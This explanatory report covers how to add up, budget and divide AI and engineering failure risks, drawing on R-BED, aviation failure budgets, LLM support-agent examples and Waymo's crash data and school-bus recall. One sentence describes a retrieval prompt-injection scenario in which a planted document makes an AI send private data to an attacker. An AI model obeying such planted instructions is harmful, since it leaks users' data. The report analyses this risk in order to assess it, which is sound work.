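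Srivastava allows adding up losses measured in units such as dollars, but rejects a composite score for the system. Such a score would let good test results make up for a missing check on refunds. R-BED sorts the evidence under thirteen headings, from data quality to legal consequences, and nobody may score, weight or multiply them. Srivastava also doesn't put a price on harms such as loss of dignity to add them to financial ones.

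Ziosi and colleagues describe similar difficulties in adding up the risks of the most capable AI systems. Aggregation loses information, the risks affect one another, and a financial loss, an injury and an act of discrimination may have no common unit. They find little research on whether other industries' methods would work for AI. But because R-BED does not combine risks into one figure, it gives a company no rule for choosing between an agent that is better on privacy and one that is better on refunds. Srivastava acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

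### Simulating a year of losses

The support agent's expected loss is $96,000 a year, but the company may also want to know how much it could lose in a bad year. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer simulates a year by drawing a random number of failures for each mode and a random cost for each failure, then adding up all the costs. It repeats this many thousands of times. Sorting the simulated years by total loss shows how often the loss exceeds any given amount.

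For the support agent, the result can be worked out by hand. Modes A, B and C occur so often that they cost about $72,000 in almost any year. The rest of the cost depends on the number of disclosures. This table assumes that disclosures are independent of one another and cost $20,000 each.

| Disclosures in the year | Probability | Total loss, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $72,000 |
| 1 | 36% | $92,000 |
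| 2 | 22% | $112,000 |
| 3 | 9% | $132,000 |
| 4 or more | 3% | $152,000 or more |

The company can now say that it has about a 3% chance of losing more than $140,000 in a year. Murray and colleagues regard claims of this form as the main output of a quantitative risk model.

The 3% chance of losing more than $140,000 depends much more on the assumptions than the average of $96,000 does. If disclosures came in batches of ten whenever the search index broke, the average could stay the same, but the chance of such a loss would be 11%, and in those years the loss would be at least $272,000. Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If the engineers think the true disclosure rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 per million, the average is still one per million, but the chance of losing more than $140,000 is about 9%.

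Any report therefore needs a separate tail figure, calculated for the whole system, because the tail figures for individual failures can't be added together the way averages can. For example, two independent failures might each have a 0.8% chance of costing $1 million in a given year. Each has a 99th-percentile annual loss of zero, because its chance of occurring is below 1%. But the chance that at least one occurs is about 1.6%, so the 99th-percentile loss for the two combined is $1 million.

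### Adding up the risks of advanced AI

Wisakanto and colleagues apply these methods to harms much larger than a bad refund. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, and of the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios, reasoning forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document in a system's knowledge base, and when the AI later retrieves it, the instructions inside cause the AI to send private data to the attacker.

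The assessors then break each scenario down into steps, such as whether a dangerous capability exists, whether someone misuses it and whether harm follows, and place the scenario's likelihood and severity in broad bands. Each likelihood band generally covers a factor of ten. Severity has six levels, and the lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage. The support agent would barely reach that level if it leaked 500 customers' records over a weekend. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

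To summarise the system, Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level within each group of characteristics and the highest overall. They don't add the levels up, and they object to reducing an assessment to a single figure for the system because it conceals how the risks differ. Taking the maximum shows the level of the worst scenario, which an average could hide if there were many mild ones. But the maximum doesn't reflect the combined risk of several scenarios. Suppose ten independent scenarios each have a one in 2,000 chance of causing at least 700 deaths. Each gets level 4, and so does the system, although the chance that at least one of them happens is about one in 200, which would merit level 5. A separate table with the number of scenarios in each band lets a careful reader notice this combined risk.

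For a calculation that does produce totals, there is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each of which estimates the annual economic damage from one type of attack:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

To estimate the probability of success, they divided each attack into steps taken from a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They first set values for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on past cases and threat reports. They then asked how each value would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

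For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked these for implausible values. All the estimates came with ranges, which the researchers combined using Monte Carlo simulation.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage. No single factor explained the increase. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high, because the factors are multiplied. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models often predicted less damage than the experts did, with less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so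 that experts who disagree can find out exactly where.

### Failures that nobody listed

Every sum in this section leaves out failure modes that nobody has listed. Suppose users can also talk the support agent into changing the email address on someone else's account, and that this costs another eight cents per conversation on average. The company would report half of its true expected severity, and scoring the other four modes more carefully would not reveal the error. Srivastava accepts that a list can contain only what the team and the people affected can imagine. The problem is larger for general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues list comprehensiveness as one of the field's open problems, and Touzet and colleagues note that published scenarios tend to stay within a single area, such as cyberattacks.

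One way to miss fewer scenarios is to search more systematically. Wisakanto and colleagues designed their long list of characteristics for this purpose, accepting rougher estimates in exchange for wider coverage. They concede that no one can list every way AI could cause harm, and that a ready-made list may keep assessors from thinking of anything unusual. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that a model doesn't have to include every scenario. They classify attacks by attacker, target and method, and choose combinations that represent a large part of the risk. This works if the scenarios left out resemble the ones included, which is hard to check for a kind of attack that nobody has seen.

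A company can also check its list against a top-down count of failures. If reviewers read a month of conversations and find 150 failures that cost $20 or more, but the four modes on the list predict only 110, then either the list is incomplete or its probabilities are wrong. A severe-failure rate measured this way includes failures nobody foresaw, provided the reviewers recognise them. The check is weakest for rare and expensive failures, where a missing entry would matter most. Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for scenarios nobody has thought of accounts for the gap with a figure based on judgement.

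An incomplete sum can show that a system's risk is too high, but it can't show that the risk is acceptable. If the losses from the listed failures already exceed what the company can tolerate, adding another failure mode will only raise the total. If they come to less than that, failures missing from the list could still push the total over the limit.

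## How is a system-level target divided among kinds of failure?

Engineers who write requirements usually start with a target for the whole system and divide it, rather than adding up the risks of separate failures. They decide on the highest rate of severe failures they will accept from the system, then give each kind of failure a share of that rate, called a failure budget. The team in charge of refunds, for example, then has a number to meet, whatever the other teams are doing.

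### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known failure budget applies to passenger aircraft. Any failure condition that could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of all flight controls, may occur on average about once in a billion flight hours. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces this figure to British officials who certified Concorde. Their calculation was short:

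1 severe accident per million hours × 10% due to aircraft systems = 1 per 10 million hours

1 per 10 million hours ÷ 100 catastrophic conditions = 1 per billion hours for each condition

Only the one-per-million and 10% figures have evidence behind them. *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), attributes both to accident history, though the FAA describes the 10% as a rough estimate. Turning the result into a target was a policy choice. The European authorities thought it reasonable that systems in new aircraft should cause serious accidents no more often than systems in existing ones.

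The figure of 100 is a convention, "assumed, arbitrarily" in the JAA's words, and the equal split has no evidence behind it either. Both are practical, because without them nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until somebody had analysed all its systems together. With a fixed limit for each condition, the electrical system's engineers can show that they have met theirs without waiting for everyone else. But if an aircraft had 200 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be twice the target.

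The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service. This record doesn't show that 100 was the right number, because the aircraft have always had to meet other requirements too. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. The FAA also says the figures are not targets for the accident rate.

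Less severe conditions have looser limits.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

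Each limit is a hundred times as strict as the one above it, so severity determines the budget without anyone having to multiply a probability by a severity.

Engineers then divide the budget for one condition among the combinations of faults that could produce it. The total probability of these combinations must stay at about one in a billion, and further rules keep a design from relying too heavily on one protection. For example, if a catastrophe requires two faults and one of them can stay hidden for many flights, such as a failed backup, the probability that the hidden fault is present may not exceed one in 1,000. In the FAA's worked example, one pair of faults has a combined probability of only one in a billion per flight but breaks this rule. The hidden fault occurs four times in a million hours and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so its probability is 0.004. Checking for it every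 250 hours would reduce that to 0.001. A support company whose output filter could silently stop working can similarly use a more reliable filter or check the filter more often.

These multiplications are valid only if the faults are independent, so FAA expects engineers to look for common-cause failures before relying on the result.

### Which failures make up the total?

Equal shares don't reflect where failures come from. Nuclear engineers use importance measures to assess how much each component affects a total such as core damage frequency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* names two common ones. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total rate that comes from event sequences in which a given component fails. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the total would increase if that component always failed.

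A failure mode's share is its rate divided by the total failure rate, so the support agent's shares depend on which failures the company counts.

| Failure mode | Share of all failures | Share at $20 or more | Share at $200 or more | Share at $20,000 or more | Share of expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Request left unresolved | 94.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| B. Wrong billing advice | 4.7% | 90.8% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
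| C. Unauthorised refund | 0.5% | 9.1% | 99% | 0% | 25% |
| D. Disclosure of another customer's records | 0.005% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% | 25% |

Each of the four failure modes ranks first in one column, but all four tie on expected severity. Unauthorised refunds make up 99% of the failures that cost $200 or more and disclosures make up 1%, although the two have equal risk scores. The choice of measure therefore largely determines which failure engineers fix first. A company that repairs the largest contributor first would start with refunds if its threshold were $200 and with disclosures if it were $1,000.

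Risk achievement worth identifies parts that contribute little to risk because they work well. In the fault tree for disclosures, an output filter blocks 99 out of 100 wrong records. Only 1% of failures costing $200 or more involve a miss by this filter, so improving it would barely change the severe-failure rate. But if it stopped working, disclosures would rise from one to 100 per million conversations. The severe-failure rate would roughly double, from 0.000101 to 0.0002, and expected severity would rise about 26-fold, from $0.08 to $2.06.

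In work for the same regulator, Vesely, Davis and colleagues drew this distinction for reactors. They used risk achievement worth to find the features that matter most for keeping risk at its current level, and risk reduction worth to find the improvements that would lower it most. The NRC's reviewers leave the final decision about a reactor's parts to a panel of experts, partly because different measures give different insights.

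The same reasoning applies to individual software faults. In an IBM example that Zhao takes from a study by Adams, removing a hundred faults that each appear every 5,000 years reduces the failure rate only a tenth as much as removing one that appears every five years. A team that measured progress by the number of bugs fixed would rate the hundred fixes higher. It could easily make this mistake because tests designed to find faults favour hard and suspicious inputs, which may be rare in ordinary use.

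Adams's lesson is based only on failure rates, not severity. Suppose the five-year fault costs $1 each time it appears and each of the 5,000-year faults costs $20,000. Removing the five-year fault would save 20 cents a year, while removing the hundred rare ones would save $400 a year.

### Dividing the support agent's limit

Suppose the company decides that failures costing $200 or more may occur in at most 0.00005 of conversations, or five a month. The current rate of 0.000101 is about twice that. Even with no disclosures, the rate would be 0.0001, so unauthorised refunds have to fall. The company could divide the limit in several ways.

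| | Rate for C | Rate for D | Expected severity of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | $0.04 |
| D stays as it is | 0.000049 | 0.000001 | $0.03 |
| Both fall by the same proportion | 0.0000495 | 0.0000005 | $0.02 |
| Equal shares | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | $0.505 |

All three divisions meet the limit. With equal shares, unauthorised refunds would have to fall by three-quarters, but disclosures could become 25 times as common, and the two modes together could cost over twelve times as much as they do now. Equal shares are less dangerous in aviation because all 100 conditions belong to the same severity class. The support company could get the same protection by adding a second limit, such as one in a million, for failures costing $20,000 or more.

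The easiest division to carry out is probably to cut unauthorised refunds by 51% and leave the rate of disclosures unchanged. These refunds happen about ten times a month, so engineers have cases to study and can soon see whether a repair has worked.

The company might also keep part of the limit in reserve for failure modes that nobody has listed. If it held back a fifth, the budget for refunds would shrink from 0.000049 to 0.000039. The size of the reserve would be a judgement, like aviation's figure of 100.

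### Budgets for systems that contain AI

Aviation's method was not meant to give software a numerical share of the target. The JAA considers the method not directly applicable to software because nobody can assess the number or kinds of errors that remain after testing. Regulators instead control how developers build and check the software.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how to derive a number for a machine-learning component. Its case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, using an image model to recognise objects.

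They started with what the vehicle had to do, such as keeping a safe distance from the equipment it inspects. They then examined the data passing between its parts and asked what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. A wrong label from the image model, for instance, could lead to erratic navigation or a collision. They arranged these chains of events in a fault tree, with the loss of a safe distance at the top. Engineers can start from a tolerable probability for that event and work down the tree to the error rate the image model must meet. They can try different divisions among the components until they find a practical one. If the model misses its target, developers can retrain it or improve another component.

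Dong and colleagues never set a numerical target at the top of the tree. They wanted to use the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, as aviation had used its accident record, but the data were lacking. They could estimate how often the image model was wrong, but without a target they could not derive a limit to compare that estimate with. This problem is likely to be common wherever AI takes over work whose failures nobody has been counting.

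Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, take up the question of which failures should have a budget at all. RADE, or risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, is a framework for choosing how to deploy a language model. It separates failures whose damage has a defensible price, such as wasted staff time, from severe ones that can only be ranked, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. Priced failures go into an expected cost:

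expected failure cost = sum over priced failures of probability × damage

This sum excludes severe failures, each of which has a cap on its probability instead. Failures in the sum can also have caps. A company first rejects every system that exceeds a cap or breaks a limit on privacy, delay or resources. It then chooses the remaining system that delivers the most value after costs.

Suppose the support company puts a price on failures in modes A, B and C and caps the rate of D at one in a million. The first agent passes, and its priced failures cost six cents per conversation. The second agent fails because it discloses records three times as often, however much money it might save elsewhere. If the company also capped the rate of unauthorised refunds at 0.00005, the first agent would fail too, and neither would be ready for use.

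Abbas and colleagues would question some of the prices in the example. An unauthorised refund moves money from the company to a customer, so they would count only the net damage, which could be well below $200. They also want prices to include harm to users and bystanders. They would cap a failure by default if its harm falls on people who never accepted the risk or if the price of that harm is guesswork. Because the operator benefits from low prices and loose caps, they don't want it to set either alone. The framework is conceptual, has no supporting experiments, and doesn't specify how strict a cap should be.

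*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) combines all severities in a single budget. A critical failure counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The budget per 1,000 requests is 1 for consequential decisions such as credit, 5 for customer-facing services, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. If the support agent's failure modes are rated from low to critical in order, the calculation is as follows.

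| Failure mode | Weight | Failures per 1,000 conversations | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Request left unresolved | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| B. Wrong billing advice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C. Unauthorised refund | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D. Disclosure of another customer's records | 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | | | 11.203 |

The agent uses more than twice its customer-facing allowance of 5, and unresolved requests account for 89% of the total. If the company eliminated those, the agent would use only 24% of the allowance. Disclosures could then become a thousand times as common, at 100 a month, and the agent would still use only 84% of the allowance, which is a warning in Bajaj's scheme but not a breach. A disclosure weighs only six times as much as an unresolved request, so a budget of this kind can't replace a separate cap on severe failures.

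One of Bajaj's examples also contains an arithmetic error. A credit assistant has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests. Under the formula, these failures use 5% of the allowance, which is healthy, but the published table gives 50% and a warning.

The count includes only failures that somebody has noticed. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning that monitoring did not reveal them. A system can therefore appear to be within its budget because some of its failures went unnoticed.

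### Failure modes that share one set of weights

An aircraft manufacturer can often improve one system without changing how another fails. But most of the support agent's failures come from one language model with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so retraining it to reduce one kind of failure can make others more or less common.

Dong and colleagues saw a related effect in a second case study, of a ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. They trained its image model on deliberately disturbed images to make it more robust, which had worked for the underwater vehicle. But the model's mean average precision, a measure of how well it finds and labels objects, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. Abbas and colleagues cite similar findings that training language models on new material can damage unrelated abilities.

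Suppose the support company retrains its model to be stricter about refunds, and the rate of unauthorised refunds falls to its budget of 0.000049. If disclosures rise from one to three per million at the same time, the severe-failure rate is 0.000052, which is over the limit even though the refund team has met its budget. Expected severity rises from $0.08 to about $0.11. The company would wait more than three months, on average, for the next disclosure to appear in its logs. After each retraining, it would have to measure every failure mode again, including those that nobody meant to change.

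A general-purpose model also serves many companies, each with its own budgets. An update that helps one company's programmers could use up another company's allowance for disclosures, and the affected company may not know about the change. Bajaj describes developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 who reported that its behaviour had changed without an announced update. They learned of the change from forum posts instead of their own monitoring.

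Abbas and colleagues suggest a simple check on updates. The company runs the old and new versions on the same requests and measures how often they choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining, handing over to a person or authorising an action. Staff can then examine the requests where the versions differ. The check would show if a new version had started to authorise refunds that the old one declined. However, it could miss mode D, because an answer containing somebody else's records counts as the same type of outcome as a correct answer.

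Budgets are easier to enforce for parts of the system that don't share the model's weights. The payment hold, which stops nine out of ten unauthorised refunds, would lower the rate of failures costing $200 or more from 0.000101 to 0.000011. The model could then attempt almost five times as many unauthorised refunds as it does now before the system reached its limit of 0.00005. Abbas and colleagues recommend this kind of separation for support systems, so that the model drafts an explanation of a refund and a separate check decides whether to issue it. The company would still have to test the hold after updating the model, because the new model might make bad refunds that staff find harder to recognise.

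## Can a good overall rate hide an unacceptable failure?

Makers of driverless cars report crash rates for a whole fleet, but regulators and the public also judge how the cars behave in particular situations. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, has a low injury rate by every comparison so far. Yet US regulators have spent more than a year investigating why its cars have driven past stopped school buses.

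### Waymo's crash rates at three severities

Waymo's public data hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The exposure unit is a million miles.

| Severity threshold | Waymo's rate | 95% confidence interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |
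| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals on graphs but doesn't print the endpoints. The intervals in the table were calculated using the method Waymo names, an exact Poisson interval, and the crash counts its percentages imply, about 183, 80 and 3. Human drivers would have had about 1,024, 437 and 58 crashes over the same distance.

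With only three crashes, the true rate of serious crashes could be almost three times the estimate, though that would still be less than a sixth of the human rate. The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles it has driven there, so zero could easily be luck.

The hub's last threshold, "serious injury or worse," includes deaths. If it counted serious injuries alone, a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear to make the roads safer. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate rate for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference.

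### Matching the cars with human drivers

A raw comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report far smaller collisions than human drivers do. In 41% of its reported collisions (leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries to correct for this. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks this way.

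Researchers also have to count the same thing for human drivers and Waymo. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. A Waymo car that travels 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has the same rate of crashed vehicles, but it would look twice as bad if researchers counted crashes for people and crashed vehicles for Waymo. The hub counts crashed vehicles for both.

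Crash rates also vary by location. Human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses local records, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it shows whether Waymo improves on today's traffic, which is a lower standard than driving as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo also cites a study with a stricter comparison, which the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than newer cars, the stricter comparison, and 92% fewer than all cars.

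In June 2025 Waymo narrowed the hub's display to the three thresholds in the table and moved the comparison of police-reported crashes to a downloadable file. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that the three remaining outcomes measure safety directly, and that Californian police records miss many crashes that only damage property. That September it announced that it would drop the comparison for crashes with any damage, because NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had changed its reporting rules. Crashes without injuries and with damage of $1,000 or less now count only if they involve a single vehicle or if the driverless car struck something, and no data on human drivers follow that rule.

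These are sound reasons, but the narrower display probably makes the cars look a little safer than they are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile but only 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The researchers judged, case by case, which of 736 reported crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles.

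Results also varied by city. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Missing police records in California might explain part of San Francisco's figure, though the rate in Los Angeles, also in California, was 71% lower than the human rate. IIHS accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but it considers the federal data too poor for monitoring a large expansion. Companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo does, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

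### Totals and single situations

The rates above are aggregate-level measures. They cover residual risk, the risk left after all precautions, across everything the cars do. An event-level measure shows whether a car behaves acceptably in one kind of situation, such as at a red light. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, uses both when deciding whether to release new software, and they see no need to choose between the two.

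Suppose a company's new release prevents 100 crashes a year at junctions but causes 10 new ones with cyclists at roundabouts. The total falls by 90, so the release passes any test of the total. The company would also need a test of roundabouts to find that they now contribute far more crashes than they should.

Waymo has twelve criteria for releasing its software. For one, an aggregate measure, Waymo uses real and simulated driving to predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity, and compares these rates with a human benchmark. Another, collision-avoidance testing, combines the two approaches. Engineers put the software through conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out in front of it, and compare it with a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the conflict (Waymo calls this model NIEON). Each scenario counts for or against the software,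 depending on whether it avoids the collision or makes injury less likely where the model driver doesn't. Engineers then add up the results within each group of similar scenarios, and each group has its own minimum score.

The groups stop good results with cars from making up for bad results with pedestrians, but the score within a group is still a kind of average. Suppose a group has 100 scenarios, and the software does better than the model driver in 12, worse in five and equally well in the rest. The software does better overall, even if all five involve a child stepping out from behind a bus. Smaller groups would expose this, but each would hold fewer scenarios, so its score would be less certain.

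This test also covers only dangers that somebody else creates. A car that breaks a traffic rule falls under a different criterion. For that criterion, Waymo turns road rules into testable requirements and sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios. For the rules it prioritizes, it also compares the predicted compliance rate, either per mile or per encounter, with a target.

No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues don't believe anyone can yet add up risks from such different sources, so senior staff weigh the results together. A single failed indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. Waymo's Safety Board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on the miles driven in a particular city. The paper doesn't include the targets, so outsiders can't tell how badly the software would have to do in one group for Waymo to block its release.

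### The cars that passed stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, after media reports about a car in Atlanta, the regulator NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo gave its own account that December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After software dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, some cars waiting for a school bus drove on because the software classified them as being in its way. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first such case on 22 September, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations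 and no collisions. In early December its Safety Board considered, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles.

By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. Its letter to Waymo, quoted in Government Technology, described a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus pickup and drop-off times. In late November Topka, who runs the regulator's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo declined to stop.

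The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles driven by people also passed the bus. This failure differed from the one in the recall because the car had stopped correctly and the remote assistant, who was meant to be a safeguard, gave the wrong answer.

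In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo finished the update, and mentions six violations in Atlanta. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March.

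The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the update was much longer, so most of the incidents could have happened after the update even if each car had become less likely to pass a bus. The count does show that the update didn't end the problem. The regulator has to decide whether that makes the update inadequate, and it hasn't yet.

### Does a low injury rate answer the complaint?

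When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. In the same statement, quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, he accepted that the cars' behaviour "should be better". The current data support the claim about pedestrians, since Waymo has had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93.

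Driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anybody doesn't add to any crash rate, so Waymo's figures would be the same if its cars had stopped for every bus or for none, as long as no crash resulted. If one child had been seriously injured, the number of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

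Assessing the complaint requires a rate with a different exposure unit, the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Neither figure is public. Koopman tries to work around this with data from Austin, where Waymo had 24 violations by January and a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 violations for every 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations in total in an area of roughly 700,000 residents, or about one for every 100 people.

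This comparison is rough because a robotaxi works through the day and presumably meets many more school buses than a private car does. If it met twelve times as many, the difference would disappear. Koopman's other figure from Austin is harder to discount. About 98% of the drivers who received a violation in the first semester didn't get a second one. But Waymo's cars, which all run nearly the same software, kept passing buses after the company changed it.

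Koopman also doubts that the mileage record is good evidence about the current cars, since Waymo drove many of those miles with earlier software. Waymo reasonably pools its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. But one release introduced the school-bus fault, and a total that pools years of driving is slow to reflect such a change.

The event-level criteria were the right kind of check for this fault, but they evidently didn't keep the August software off the road. Field monitoring caught the fault later, and by the end of October Waymo had decided on a fix. The Safety Board then looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, which was at least a benchmark for the behaviour in question, instead of relying only on the overall crash rate.

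### Lives saved and who bears the risk

People who judge a system by its overall rate start from positive risk balance, the principle that a driverless car should be safer than a human-driven one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually define this as having a lower death rate than comparable human drivers. On this view, the school-bus violations are a defect to fix in a product that already prevents injuries. Waymo cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Nobody can identify which people would be harmed by the wait.

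The argument is strong when the choice is between driverless cars and none, but Austin's school district asked only for a pause during school hours. Human drivers there have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.52. If people had driven a million school-hour miles in Waymo's place, there would have been about three more injury crashes, and about one more serious crash for every six million miles. That is a real harm, and anyone who supports a pause should admit it. To show that it outweighs the danger of its cars passing school buses, Waymo would have to estimate how often a pass would injure a child, which the average crash rate for all driving doesn't show.

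An average can also improve while some people become worse off. Imagine a city where 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians suffer serious injuries each year. Driverless cars reduce occupant injuries to 30 but raise pedestrian injuries to 30. The total drops from 100 to 60, but pedestrians now suffer 50% more serious injuries, and many of them never chose to ride in a driverless car. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Koopman and a co-author, lists this transfer of risk, along with negligence and fairness, among the reasons why a lower net risk than human drivers isn't enough.

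Waymo's published figures show no such transfer to pedestrians or cyclists as a whole. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those that injured cyclists fell by 86%. The hub has no separate figure for children getting on and off school buses, who are too small a group to affect the rate for all pedestrians. The support agent's overall rate could also hide a high risk to a small group. If all of its disclosures exposed the 1% of customers who share a name with another customer, those customers would face 100 times the average risk, and the system's rate would still be one in a million conversations.

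Negligence is a separate objection that doesn't depend on the statistics. A motorist who passes a stopped school bus gets a ticket even with a perfect record and no child nearby. Koopman wants robotaxis judged the same way, and argues that they should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. Until Waymo's cars meet that standard around school buses, Koopman would have them avoid the buses or carry a human safety driver.

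Koopman concentrates on clear-cut cases that a reasonable driver would handle easily, rather than asking for perfection in every situation. A stopped school bus with flashing lights is surely one of those cases, since the law is already clear about what to do and drivers only have to wait briefly. Taken literally, the standard would be almost impossible to meet. Any driver, human or machine, will be worse than a careful person in some situations if they are defined narrowly enough, and a ban for each one would keep very safe cars off the road.

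It also matters which human driver the cars have to match. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation. Waymo said in Education Week (2026) that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, faster than its car did. *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, points out that a careful and competent driver might have approached a chaotic school drop-off more cautiously. A model that begins when the child appears can't test the effect of that earlier caution.

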